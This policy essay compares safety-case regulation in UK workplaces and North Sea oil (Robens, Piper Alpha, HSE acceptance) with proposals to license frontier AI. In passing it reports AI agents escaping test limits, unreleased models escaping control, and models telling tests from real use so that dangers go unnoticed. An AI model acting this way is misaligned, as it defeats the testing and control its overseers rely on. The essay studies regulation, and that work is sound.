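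Acceptance can also change the regulator's behaviour. Once officials have accepted a plan, they can't call it inadequate without admitting that they made a mistake. They may be slow to reopen the decision and too gentle when they investigate an accident. If so, regulators will rarely withdraw an acceptance on their own initiative, and journalists, courts or public inquiries will often find the failures first. This differs from regulatory capture, in which an industry gains influence over the body that oversees it, because even officials with no ties to the company can be reluctant to reverse a decision. Officials have less reason to defend a plan if they have only examined it, without accepting it.

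Finally, the public may take acceptance as a guarantee. Customers, investors and neighbours may ask fewer questions about an approved plant, even if the approval covered only the paperwork. The company might work as hard as before, but it would face less outside pressure.

It is hard to tell from a record with few reported problems whether any of this is happening. As the Hazards Forum discussion noted, if regulators stop finding problems or companies stop reporting near misses, the plant may be safer, or fewer people may be looking closely. Either could explain ten years without findings after a plan is accepted.

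### The argument in debates about AI

Some of the best-known early requests for AI licensing came from the industry. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", as Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts. The agency would also have had the power to revoke licences. Critics have since asked why a company would want this.

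Law professor Zephyr Teachout says in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that AI companies have asked for a federal agency to license large models, together with preemption of state laws and immunity from antitrust law. She thinks all of these requests would free the companies from the law that applies to everyone else, and that a new regulator is easier to control than an old one.

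Teachout argues that investors avoid products that could bring huge claims for damages, so a company that expects such claims has a reason to find the dangers itself, or not to build the product at all. If a licence replaced the threat of lawsuits, the company would lose that reason. But she accepts that expert agencies can help, provided that state attorneys general and private lawsuits back them up. So she objects mainly to a licence that protects the company from the rest of the law. A statute that required approval but left every right to sue intact would avoid much of her objection.

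Others have gone further and treated liability as a substitute for regulation. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, describes two examples in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (2026). At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the interests they regulate, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies. In September 2026, the investors Joe Lonsdale and David Sacks presented liability as a reason not to regulate.

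Marcus replies that aviation has both regulation and liability, and needs both. Lawsuits can take a decade or more, and it is often unclear how existing laws apply to AI. He adds that Hawley now supports both too. Marcus's reply is a good answer to the claim that regulation is unnecessary, but it doesn't settle whether approval makes a company less careful, since that could happen even in an industry with both regulation and liability.

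The AI argument closest to Robens's comes from Dean Ball, a policy researcher. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists work that governance of frontier AI should encourage, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, making models resist attempts to bypass their safeguards, watching for illicit use and giving models to the government for national security tests. Ball argues that only the developer could take "primary responsibility" for each task, a phrase that Robens's committee applied to employers and workers together. Most of the tasks need technical research and a share of the company's limited computing power. Ball concludes that governance should give developers incentives to do this work, and considers a central government regulator a poor way to provide them.

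Ball also points out that developers make small updates to their models almost every week. An accepted plan is therefore more likely to become outdated in AI than on an oil platform. Six months after an official accepted a safety case for a model, the developer might be running something quite different under the same name, and engineers who treated the case as finished would miss any risks the updates had introduced. Ball proposes overseeing the whole company, including its internal processes and the models it uses only internally. A regulator that approves plans could also require a new submission after any significant change, but it would then have to decide which changes were significant.

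Ball's own proposal is open to the Robens objection. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Developers could choose whether to take part. Certified developers would have an outside body's assurance that they had done enough, and protection from tort claims (lawsuits for compensation) over their customers' misuse of the models. Several private bodies would compete, so a developer might look for the one that was easiest to satisfy. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but a developer's incentive to satisfy the certifier would still be at least as strong as an offshore operator's incentive to satisfy the regulator.

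Other critics oppose approval for reasons that don't depend on developers becoming less careful. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, compare it with the approval of medicines, where companies must run experiments before the government will license a product. They argue that this model, "simplistically applied", suits the risks of frontier AI badly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objects to how Washington acquired its power over releases, and calls the June executive order a de facto preapproval regime.

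No American or European law has yet required frontier AI developers to get official approval for their safety plans, so there is no direct evidence of how approval affects their efforts. The argument that it weakens their responsibility rests on analogy with industries where companies and regulators have dealt with each other for decades.

### Robens's critics and defenders

The argument against approval is much weaker if Robens was wrong about why companies neglect safety, and many people thought he was. The lawyer Anthony Woolf titled his 1973 article on the report "The Wrong Approach." The Labour politician Neil Kinnock joked that the report's philosophy amounted to "If we have less law, we shall have more safety."

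The critics mainly attacked the committee's belief that employers and workers had a "greater natural identity of interest" in safety than in most other matters. The committee saw no legitimate scope for bargaining over safety. But the employer pays for a precaution and the worker suffers the injury, so they may well disagree about how much precaution is enough. Patrick Kinnersly, who wrote a 1973 handbook on workplace hazards, called the shared interest "a dangerous myth" that went along with blaming accidents on carelessness. Robert Baldwin, a legal scholar, later called the committee's view of rules and enforcement almost "starry-eyed".

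The general duties that replaced detailed rules drew similar complaints. Tasmania's 1977 Act, which drew on Robens, required "reasonable precautions". Gunningham noted in *The Industrial Safety Health and Welfare Act 1977* that critics of similar wording elsewhere thought it let industrialists avoid some of the costs of production.

Other critics focused on enforcement. The Trades Union Congress (TUC) wanted more factory inspectors and heavier fines, but according to Sirrs the committee quickly dismissed these proposals. Steve Tombs and David Whyte argued in 2010 that the Robens model collapses if any of its partners fails to do its part, for example if budget cuts prevent the Health and Safety Executive from enforcing the law. They also thought the philosophy had given governments of the 1980s and 1990s a blueprint for deregulation.

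Sirrs's history suggests that weak enforcement may have caused some of the apathy that Robens blamed on too much law. Britain had many rules before 1974, but inspectors preferred advice and persuasion to prosecution. The chief inspector argued in 1970 that rigid enforcement would lower standards because companies would stop asking for help. Under this approach, many companies ignored even basic obligations. A government survey in 1962 found that industry correctly reported less than 60 per cent of reportable accidents.

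Safety committees, in which managers and workers discuss hazards together, are an even better test. The government spent years urging companies to set them up voluntarily, yet the number in the largest workplaces fell between 1956 and 1964. In 1966 the minister of labour threatened to legislate. Employers then acted because they expected the law to force them, and by 1969 committees covered nearly 70 per cent of workers in factories with more than 50 people.

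A company that neglects safety unless pushed won't necessarily take more care just because it can't point to a regulator's approval. This problem could be worse in AI. A factory worker can see the machine and complain about it or refuse to use it, but most people a frontier model might harm don't work for the developer and can't inspect what it is building.

Robens's defenders reply that he never proposed to leave companies alone. Ashton argues that he wanted "systematic self-regulation", with written safety policies, clear responsibilities from the boardroom down and a legal duty to consult workers. His committee also wanted a single national authority to run the inspectorates. Sirrs argues that it is unfair to accuse the committee of blaming the victims, because it held managers at least as responsible for accidents as workers. The TUC and the employers' confederation, which disagreed about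 much else, wrote jointly to urge the government to legislate quickly. Even Kinnock came to strongly support the bill.

Parliament also corrected some weaknesses that the critics had identified. The committee had avoided requiring safety representatives, but from 1977 recognised trade unions had the right to appoint them. This gave workers a say that did not depend on the employer's goodwill. Ashton adds that the system has survived largely intact for fifty years and that many other countries have adopted versions of it. Its survival shows that governments and industry found it acceptable, but not that it prevented accidents.

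The defenders also reply to Tombs and Whyte that an understaffed regulator would damage an approval regime too, since overworked officials would have to either delay safe projects or accept plans they had not read properly. A general duty still binds the company when no inspector comes, although it may not deter much if prosecution is unlikely.

But this reply works only where the law contains such a duty and the duty is enforceable. New York dropped the duty from the RAISE Act before the act became law, and California's SB 53 has none. Developers in either state who cite Robens as a reason to reject official approval are relying on a scheme whose central legal duty does not apply to them.

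## The view that frontier AI needs a gatekeeper

Supporters of a gatekeeper can agree with Robens that a developer knows its own models best. But they doubt that it will always act on what it knows, and they think some mistakes would do too much harm for developers to learn by making them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of this case. Its 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though, according to a note on the paper, not every author necessarily endorsed every claim. The paper concluded that self-regulation would probably not be enough. It considered licensing as one way to enforce safety standards, and reserved it for the riskiest activities, where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate.

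### Harm that nobody can undo

A new model can have abilities that its developer neither intended nor noticed. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but that particular skills can appear suddenly, although some researchers dispute this. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might perform. Users also find more abilities after release, for example by asking the model to reason step by step, connecting it to a search engine or training it further on specialist data.

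Safeguards don't reliably make up for this, because attackers keep finding ways around them. Many more people can misuse a trained model than could build one, because a model costs far less to run than to create. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites, in violation of Meta's terms.

If an open-weight model turned out to be dangerous, a regulator could fine the developer but couldn't get the copies back. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), a bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. That could work for a model on the company's own servers, but once the weights are public, the company has nothing to shut down, so the harm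 can only be prevented before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak safeguards for irreversible release among the ten gaps it identified in the British framework.

The argument is weaker for a closed model, because its developer can withdraw it. A power to block might be enough for such a model, unless serious harm could happen before officials noticed the danger, as it could if someone obtained a workable weapon design from the model in its first week.

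Approval at release can also come too late. Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that thieves can steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally, so they suggested governments might need to license development too. They cited US rules that require special certification for experimental aircraft, and registration and inspections for people who handle certain dangerous pathogens.

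Events in 2026 have strengthened this point. In July several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. The chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee noted the escape in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter asking the AI minister whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Approval before public release would not have covered the escape, which happened during testing. In November the AI Security Institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Burnham quoted the warning in an exchange published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

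In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of the day could be excessive. The evidence has since moved towards their threshold for licensing. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than finding one, but in each case the company that wanted to sell the model decided whether the remaining doubt was acceptable.

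### Pressure from competitors

In September 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee invited four leading developers to give evidence. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists possible questions, including what stops competition between companies or countries from producing a race to the bottom in safety.

Suppose two developers have similar models almost ready, and thorough testing would take each of them another two months. If one skips the tests, it gets the early customers and the revenue to train its next model. The other loses those customers, while most of the benefit of its testing goes to people who will never buy anything from it. Both might prefer that both test, but neither can count on the other to do so. A gatekeeper could solve this by making both wait until they have tested.

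A law with penalties also applies to every competitor, so supporters of a gatekeeper need to explain why penalties aren't enough. According to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), rich technology companies often treat regulatory fines as a routine annual expense, whereas a drug company can't sell a drug without approval. California's maximum penalty of $1 million supports this, since it is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the law's top tier and much less for the largest. The EU's maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover would be harder to absorb. The argument for a gatekeeper is therefore strongest against laws with weak penalties.

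A national gatekeeper also can't make foreign rivals slow down. It can keep them out of its market, but they can still train and release models elsewhere. A domestic developer will say that waiting puts it behind. Anderljung and colleagues added that regulation can entrench the largest companies, and suggested subsidies to help smaller ones pay for compliance.

### Who should decide which risks to accept

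When a developer's safety framework sets the level of danger at which the developer will stop, the developer is in effect deciding how much risk other people must bear. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to make such decisions. Its chair, Liam Byrne, said in October in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), "we cannot allow AI companies freedom to unleash dangers they cannot control."

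American campaigners make a similar argument. In a letter to Senate leaders in September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Cause asked Congress to let the government set mandatory safety standards. They wrote that companies had repeatedly endangered users and had not been fully open about incidents in which unreleased models escaped control. Polls cited by Anderljung and colleagues suggest that the public may be sympathetic. In January 2022, 52% of Americans supported a regulator that would approve certain AI systems in advance, and 70% did in a later survey.

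Supporters of a gatekeeper sometimes want more than this argument justifies. A government can set the acceptable level of risk in a published standard and punish companies that exceed it, without approving each model. In its letter, the coalition asked for binding standards and mandatory independent evaluations, but did not ask that developers wait for an official's consent.

A gatekeeper doesn't guarantee a public decision, either. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained in July 2026 that outsiders didn't know what had made Fable and GPT-5.6 too dangerous to release, or what then made them safe enough. If the standard is secret, the decision has moved from a company to a few officials, and voters still can't judge it. Supporters who favor approval because it would make the decision public therefore need the regulator to publish its standard and its reasons.

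### What developers have promised on their own

A developer that writes its own framework chooses the danger threshold, designs the tests and interprets the results, and it profits if the results allow a release. Whether this produces weak plans is partly an empirical question.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, with supporting quotations and their reasoning for each. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%.

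They also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any of the 12 had already promised on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
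| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

The widest gap is in governance, where companies could copy long-established practice from other industries. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers outside a fixed list. The frameworks also hedged major decisions, such as whether to pause development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate".

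The scores measure written commitments, and companies may be more or less careful in practice than their frameworks suggest. The method records whether a commitment exists without assessing its quality, and the scoring involves judgement. The research was done at SaferAI, and the benchmark comes from earlier work whose lead author, Campos, also worked on this study. A company could reasonably object that a young industry shouldn't have to match nuclear power yet, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. The 54% figure is less open to that objection because it includes only commitments that some competitor has already made, but no company has shown that it could keep all of them at once.

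Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Companies often don't publish a record of changes with reasons, so outsiders struggle to tell a sensible update from a weakened commitment. Several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

Two revisions from 2025 show how this can happen. In April OpenAI changed its Preparedness Framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, and to check first that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. In May, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it no longer required protection against theft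 by sophisticated insiders. Claude Opus 4 was the first model Anthropic released under that standard.

Both changes may have been reasonable. A company might conclude that a safeguard achieves nothing when a rival's unprotected model is freely available, or that it had promised security no company could yet provide. But each company judged its own reasons, when the old promise had become inconvenient. Under an acceptance regime, it would have had to persuade an official before loosening its plan. It might also have had to ask before tightening it, and practitioners told the Hazards Forum that companies are already reluctant to reopen documents a regulator has accepted.

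These findings show that voluntary frameworks are often vague, but legislators could address this without a gatekeeper, for example by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU Code does. Precise commitments would also help any regulator, because regulators can't check whether a company has kept a promise to act "as appropriate".

### Why a veto produces evidence

Carpenter and Ezell give the most developed account of what approval adds, based on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines. A law can require tests without giving the regulator a veto, or give it a veto without requiring tests, but each power makes the other more effective. Because the test results determine whether a drug reaches the market, the company has to run the tests the way the regulator wants.

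The regulator usually demands stronger evidence than the company would need to convince itself, so the company runs more tests. Carpenter and Ezell consider these tests the main cost of the system, more than the official decision. Drug companies earn most from their newest products. Even a very profitable company needs the regulator's goodwill because it will soon submit another application. Frontier developers release new models more often than drug companies launch drugs, so the incentive to keep the regulator's goodwill could be strong in AI too.

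Their doubts about using the same system for frontier AI start with the product. A drug is a particular molecule, so the regulator can pool data from thousands of patients who took the same thing. Pooling is harder for an AI model because it keeps changing after release. Drug regulators also know which harms to look for. They have decades of measurements of liver damage, for example, and can estimate how likely it is and what it leads to. For AI, some of the worst possible harms have never happened.

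Tests tend to cover dangers that people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell recall that regulators stress-tested financial institutions before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

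Some conditions are more favourable. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that data centre operators may be able to detect it, and only a few companies can afford it. Carpenter and Ezell stress that other conditions could develop with better tests and experience of lighter regulation. Supporters of approval also see a need for preparation. *Certified Safe* makes three urgent recommendations for anyone who wants effective approval regulation in the next few years, and four more that governments should seriously pursue before applying it to frontier models.

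Carpenter and Ezell list a 2023 framework from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal among the proposals that involved licensing. According to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026), the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on their current AI bill.

### Can approval dilute a duty that nobody enforces?

The simplest answer that supporters of a gatekeeper can give to the Robens tradition is that approval can't weaken a responsibility that doesn't exist in practice. The American state laws lack the general duty that Robens relied on, and mostly hold companies to promises they wrote themselves. If those promises are as vague as Stelling and colleagues found, there is little responsibility for approval to weaken.

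The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that British law gives the large companies that develop AI systems far too much freedom to shift liability to the businesses that use those systems, which are often less powerful and less able to spot risks. The committee wanted responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent harm, a principle close to Robens's own, and thought this would require new law.

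This reply is only partly right. EU law already places duties on developers directly, American victims can sue, and companies care about their reputations and the opinions of their own staff. A badly drafted approval law could weaken all of these. And if the problem is the lack of an enforced duty, a legislature could create one and provide for its enforcement. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under that option, developers would have to justify their conduct but would not need approval first.

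Supporters of a gatekeeper also argue that a developer that must prove its model is safe will work harder than one that only has to describe its precautions. Carpenter and Ezell's account supports this, but also suggests a point at which the developer might stop making that effort.

Suppose a developer would release a model once its tests left a 5% chance of a serious hidden danger, but the regulator requires 1%. The developer keeps testing until it reaches 1%, and the public is safer. But approval gives it no reason to continue to 0.5%, even if that would take only another week. The requirement could also reduce testing at a more cautious company, which might have gone to 0.5% on its own but may now stop at 1% because its rivals can release at that level with official backing.

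Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on where the danger comes from. If a single reckless release could cause a catastrophe, improving the worst developer matters more than a small loss of care at the best one. But that loss could matter more if the most careful company also has the most capable models.

Nobody can yet produce reliable figures like these for a frontier model. A regulator would probably have to require specific tests for specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Developers could then neglect any danger the regulator hadn't listed. They already do little to look for unlisted dangers, so approval wouldn't create this problem, but it could make the official list seem complete.

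Drug regulation offers some evidence of how companies behave once they have a regulator's approval. Companies often promise the FDA that they will do further studies after a drug goes on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 such commitments and submitted another 8 for review, leaving 51, or 60%, unfinished. Some of the unfinished studies may have needed more time, and the FDA may not have pressed hard for them. But the pattern fits both sides of the argument, because companies did the work required for approval and were much slower with the work they had promised to do afterward.

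It also casts doubt on the idea that a company will keep behaving well because it needs the next approval. Drug companies had new products on the way in those five years, but most of the promised studies weren't finished. Anderljung and colleagues proposed that a developer should keep its licence only while it met the safety standards, and should repeat its risk assessment when significant new information about a model emerged. For that to work, the regulator would have to be willing to withdraw permission for a model that many people were already using.

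## The view that acceptance can leave responsibility with the operator

Some people accept that official approval can make a company less careful, but think lawmakers can prevent this by writing the law so that it limits what approval means and the company keeps its own duties afterwards. The main working example is offshore oil and gas in Britain, where operators have needed official acceptance of their safety cases since the 1990s.

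### Why Cullen recommended acceptance

On 6 July 1988 the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by the oil company Occidental, started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve. Gas condensate leaked and exploded. The fire burst the oil and gas lines one after another, and the flames reached about 200 metres, according to the Loss Prevention Bulletin. The disaster killed 167 people.

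Cullen's inquiry relied heavily on survivors and experts, because little physical evidence remained and none of the platform's senior managers had survived. It found that Occidental had a permit system meant to prevent this kind of mistake, but that workers did not follow it properly. Government inspectors had visited the platform only weeks before the disaster, but Cullen judged their inspections too superficial to test how the company managed safety.

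Cullen knew the 1979 committee's objection that licensing moves responsibility away from the operator. In the 1996 lecture, Cullen attributed the choice of formal acceptance to "the particular hazards which exist offshore". A platform's crew live beside the wells and pipelines and cannot easily escape a fire.

The inquiry's report gave a fuller reason. It described a safety case as mainly a way for the company to assure itself that its operations were safe. Demonstrating this to a regulator came second, but workers and the public could legitimately expect it. The demonstration also gave the regulator a sound basis for control. On this view, the company does the assessment for its own benefit, and the need for acceptance makes sure the assessment gets done.

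The government immediately accepted all 106 of the report's recommendations (Barrell, 1992). New platforms could not start operating until the regulator had accepted their safety cases, and existing ones had to submit theirs as soon as practicable (ministerial statement, Hansard, 1990). Ministers presented this as making companies more responsible. The energy secretary told the Commons in March 1991 that the report "confirms where responsibilities for safety should, and must, lie" (Hansard). That September, *Safety Management Changing in U.K. North Sea* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) described the new system as "transferring safety responsibility to the operator", even though the authorities would have to approve each case.

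This is the reverse of what the 1979 committee feared, because acceptance replaced a different kind of regulation offshore. Operators had worked under rigid rules that were the same for every installation and enforced by inspectors, and they could treat safety as a matter of passing inspections. The rules had not made the companies very accountable either. Woolfson (1993), in *Five years later, they are still in peril on the sea*, wrote that the oil majors had run the industry "virtually on their own terms". Having to find their own hazards and defend their own controls gave operators more to do than the old system had.

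Most leading frontier developers already write safety frameworks, so a law requiring them to do so would change less than a similar law did in the North Sea. Most of the benefit would have to come from officials' questions about the plans and from the duties attached to them.

### What the regulator means by acceptance

The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE at the time, adopted a general policy on permissioning in 2003. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the draft responded to calls for greater clarity about why the authorities impose permissioning regimes. Under Principle 4 of the policy, a regulator that accepts a safety case expresses satisfaction with the duty holder's approach but does not vouch for the result.

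HSE's guidance to its inspectors, *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005*, states that acceptance "does not mean that the installation is safe". The inspector has to decide whether the company's safety case presents a reasoned argument for health and safety. The safety case must contain the facts that the regulations require, and the company must have planned to correct any apparent breach of the law that is not trivial. The company must also demonstrate that its management system, audits and assessment of major hazards are adequate.

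To "demonstrate" something in a safety case means to show it, not to prove it. HSE tells inspectors to use professional judgement instead of scrutinising everything, and they base their decisions on the company's information without verifying it. A deliberately misleading safety case is therefore a serious contravention, because HSE would have accepted it on a false basis.

This narrow meaning limits how far acceptance can protect a company. After an accident, the operator can say that HSE found its reasoning adequate on paper, but not that HSE found the platform safe. The operator has a better argument under one of HSE's criteria, which says inspectors are supposed to treat a demonstration as deficient if further measures to reduce risk are reasonably practicable. If HSE accepted the case, it presumably saw no such measures, and an operator prosecuted for leaving out a reasonable precaution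 would probably point this out. The court could still convict, because HSE may have lacked information or made a mistake, but officials would have to explain why they had not asked for the precaution.

People outside the regulator may also understand acceptance differently. In a survey of 1,102 offshore workers for HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), almost one in four believed that safety cases were HSE's instructions to companies to make improvements, and more than one in five thought HSE was responsible for producing them. The workers' lives depended on these documents, and most said they had received information about the regulations. Users of an AI model would probably know much less about what a regulator had accepted.

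The same survey asked workers how they felt about requiring every installation to have an accepted safety case. Some 72% said it made them more confident that companies were managing or reducing the risks. This confidence is reasonable if acceptance improves safety. But it could also lead workers to ask fewer questions, and the survey did not test whether it did.

### Duties that continue after acceptance

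After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion in the Gulf of Mexico, the European Union passed a new directive on offshore safety (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Britain put it into law through *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which cover the territorial sea and the continental shelf. HSE now shares the decision on oil and gas safety cases with the secretary of state. The government has since extended the regulations to carbon storage and offshore hydrogen, as their current text shows.

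The 2015 rules keep the requirement for acceptance but also place duties on the operator. Its corporate policy on preventing major accidents must take account of its "primary responsibility" for controlling the risks its operations create and for continuously improving that control. If one of its activities significantly increases the risk of a major accident, the operator must reduce the risk to as low as is reasonably practicable, suspending the activity if necessary, and then tell the regulator within 24 hours. The general duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act also still apply.

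These duties address one of the main worries about approval, that a company will stop at whatever standard the regulator accepts. If a developer had met a regulator's limit of a 1% chance of hidden danger and could reach 0.5% with another week of testing, a duty like the British one would require the extra week unless the time and expense were grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The company couldn't argue that 1% was all the law required, though the duty works only if the company expects someone to enforce it.

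The 2015 rules also keep it an offence to depart from an accepted safety case. The operator has a defence if following a procedure would not have been in the best interests of people's health and safety and there was too little time to revise the case. A manager in an emergency therefore can't be sure that following the accepted plan will be enough, because the law allows such departures and the separate duty to control risk may require them.

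Making a plan binding can encourage a company to promise less, and the California law may have this effect. Offshore, the regulator can reject a weak safety case, and the operator can't start until the regulator accepts one. HSE also tells inspectors to enforce the offence of not following the case only for significant matters, so operators have less reason to strip useful detail from it. A law that only requires companies to file their plans has neither safeguard unless the legislature adds it.

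Under independent verification, outside experts similarly check the equipment while the company keeps the responsibility. HSE planned this system to replace the certificates of fitness that operators still relied on in the early 1990s to show that their equipment was sound. The company must now list every part of the installation whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. It then appoints a verifier, who must not check anything they have been responsible for.

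The verifier helps draw up the checking scheme, examines and tests the equipment, and reports to the operator. The operator must act on the reports and record what it did, along with any reservations the verifier had about the scheme. According to HSE's guidance on the 2005 rules, the verifier has no duties under them. If the verifier is incompetent or misses a critical part, HSE takes action against the operator. Under the 2015 rules, an operator that blames an outsider for a failed scheme must prove that it took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence itself.

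A company doesn't transfer its duty by hiring an outside expert. The White House accord of September 2026 also expects developers to hire their own auditors, but no regulator checks whether the auditors are competent, and developers have no legal duty to act on what the auditors find.

Finally, the rules make acceptance provisional. The company must thoroughly review its safety case at least every five years and send the regulator a summary. The regulator can order a review or specific revisions at any time, but must explain why it thinks each revision is necessary. If it does not accept the company's revisions, it can suspend the case, and the installation must stop operating. It can also prohibit operation if it concludes that the safety measures in a case are insufficient.

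These powers make it harder for a company to treat an accepted plan as finished. They help less when officials are reluctant to admit that they accepted a bad plan, because the same regulator has to use the powers. They also make honesty more burdensome, because a material change to a safety case takes effect only after the regulator accepts it, and the company must normally submit the change three months in advance. That delay may partly explain why companies are reluctant to revise their documents.

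The timetable would not fit frontier AI. A developer that updates its models almost every week could not wait three months for each significant change, and a review every five years would come after most models had left the market. An AI law could copy the principle but would need much shorter periods. It would also need to define "material change" so that small weekly updates trigger a review once they add up to one.

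### What else the regime needs

The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster recommended that the US develop something similar to the North Sea approach. *Explaining “Safety Case”* (Hopkins, 2012), a paper based on a talk to American regulators, argues that a working regime needs five features: the operator manages its hazards systematically, it involves its workers, it has to argue its case to the regulator, the regulator is competent, independent and well resourced, and the operator has a general duty of care. Hopkins argued that the US had only the first two.

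The general duty matters most for the question of responsibility. Hopkins illustrates this with a dispute that followed an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed $87 million in new fines, partly over the standard for the refinery's relief valves. BP replied that the standard was only an industry recommendation, and that most American refineries did not meet it for existing valves. The argument was about whether a particular rule applied, whereas under a British or Australian general duty it would have been about whether BP had done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

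American workplace law contains a general duty, but it covers only recognised hazards that are causing, or are likely to cause, death or serious physical harm. Hopkins explains why this hardly works for major accidents. A refinery has several layers of protection, so neglecting one makes an explosion more probable but still unlikely, and a prosecutor can't show that the neglect was "likely" to kill anyone. A duty on frontier developers with the same wording would have the same gap, since most people consider the worst outcomes improbable for any given model.

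The duty also lets the regulator act before an accident. If an operator proposes a standard that falls short of good practice, the regulator can reject it for not reducing the risk far enough. Hopkins credits this power with making fire protection standards higher on rigs in British waters than in the Gulf of Mexico. The comparison comes from a paper by a former Shell auditor, and other differences between the two regions could have contributed.

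Hopkins also discusses an American version of the Robens objection. James Watson, who directed the US offshore regulator, reportedly said that his agency would do very few audits of companies' new safety management systems. He chose this approach because he thought companies that relied on the government would not be engaged in the work themselves. Hopkins considers this a serious mistake, because without audits a safety case may go unused. In Hopkins's model, inspectors pick controls that the company has promised and check whether they function, without taking over the company's work. These checks give the company a reason to keep the controls working.

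A safety case can miss serious hazards when nobody outside the organisation challenges it. A Royal Air Force Nimrod crashed in Afghanistan in 2006 because of hazards that its safety case had failed to identify. The official review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The air force had approved it internally and never submitted it to an external regulator.

The Nimrod case counts against the idea that writing a safety case is enough to make an organisation think about risk. It also supports Hopkins's condition about the regulator. An official who can't follow the argument will accept a bad case as readily as a good one, which makes the endorsement meaningless. Hopkins thinks that competent regulators must be able to talk as equals with company risk managers, and that governments will have to pay them much more than regulatory staff usually earn.

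### Norway's change from approvals to consents

Norway tried to solve the same problem by changing what officials decided. In the 1970s its regulator, the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate, checked and approved equipment and documents in detail. Officials came to worry that these approvals made the state partly responsible for what it had approved, and that they encouraged companies to leave the checking to inspectors. The directorate therefore began to develop "internal control", under which a company must have its own system for ensuring it follows the law, and the regulator supervises that system. The capsize of the accommodation rig Alexander L. Kielland, which killed 123 people in 1980, added to the pressure for reform.

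In 1985 new rules replaced many of the separate approvals with consents at a few major stages, such as drilling an exploration well or starting production. By giving consent, the regulator expresses confidence that the operator can carry out the activity within the rules, but does not endorse the particular design. The operator must also see to it that its contractors comply, so it can't avoid responsibility by blaming them when something goes wrong.

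The company still has to wait for an official decision, so Norway has a gatekeeper in the sense used here. Norway differs less from Britain than the wording makes it seem, since HSE doesn't vouch for the result either. But a British official has to judge the argument that a specific platform's major hazards are under control, while the Norwegian decision depends more on whether the company has a reliable way of controlling them.

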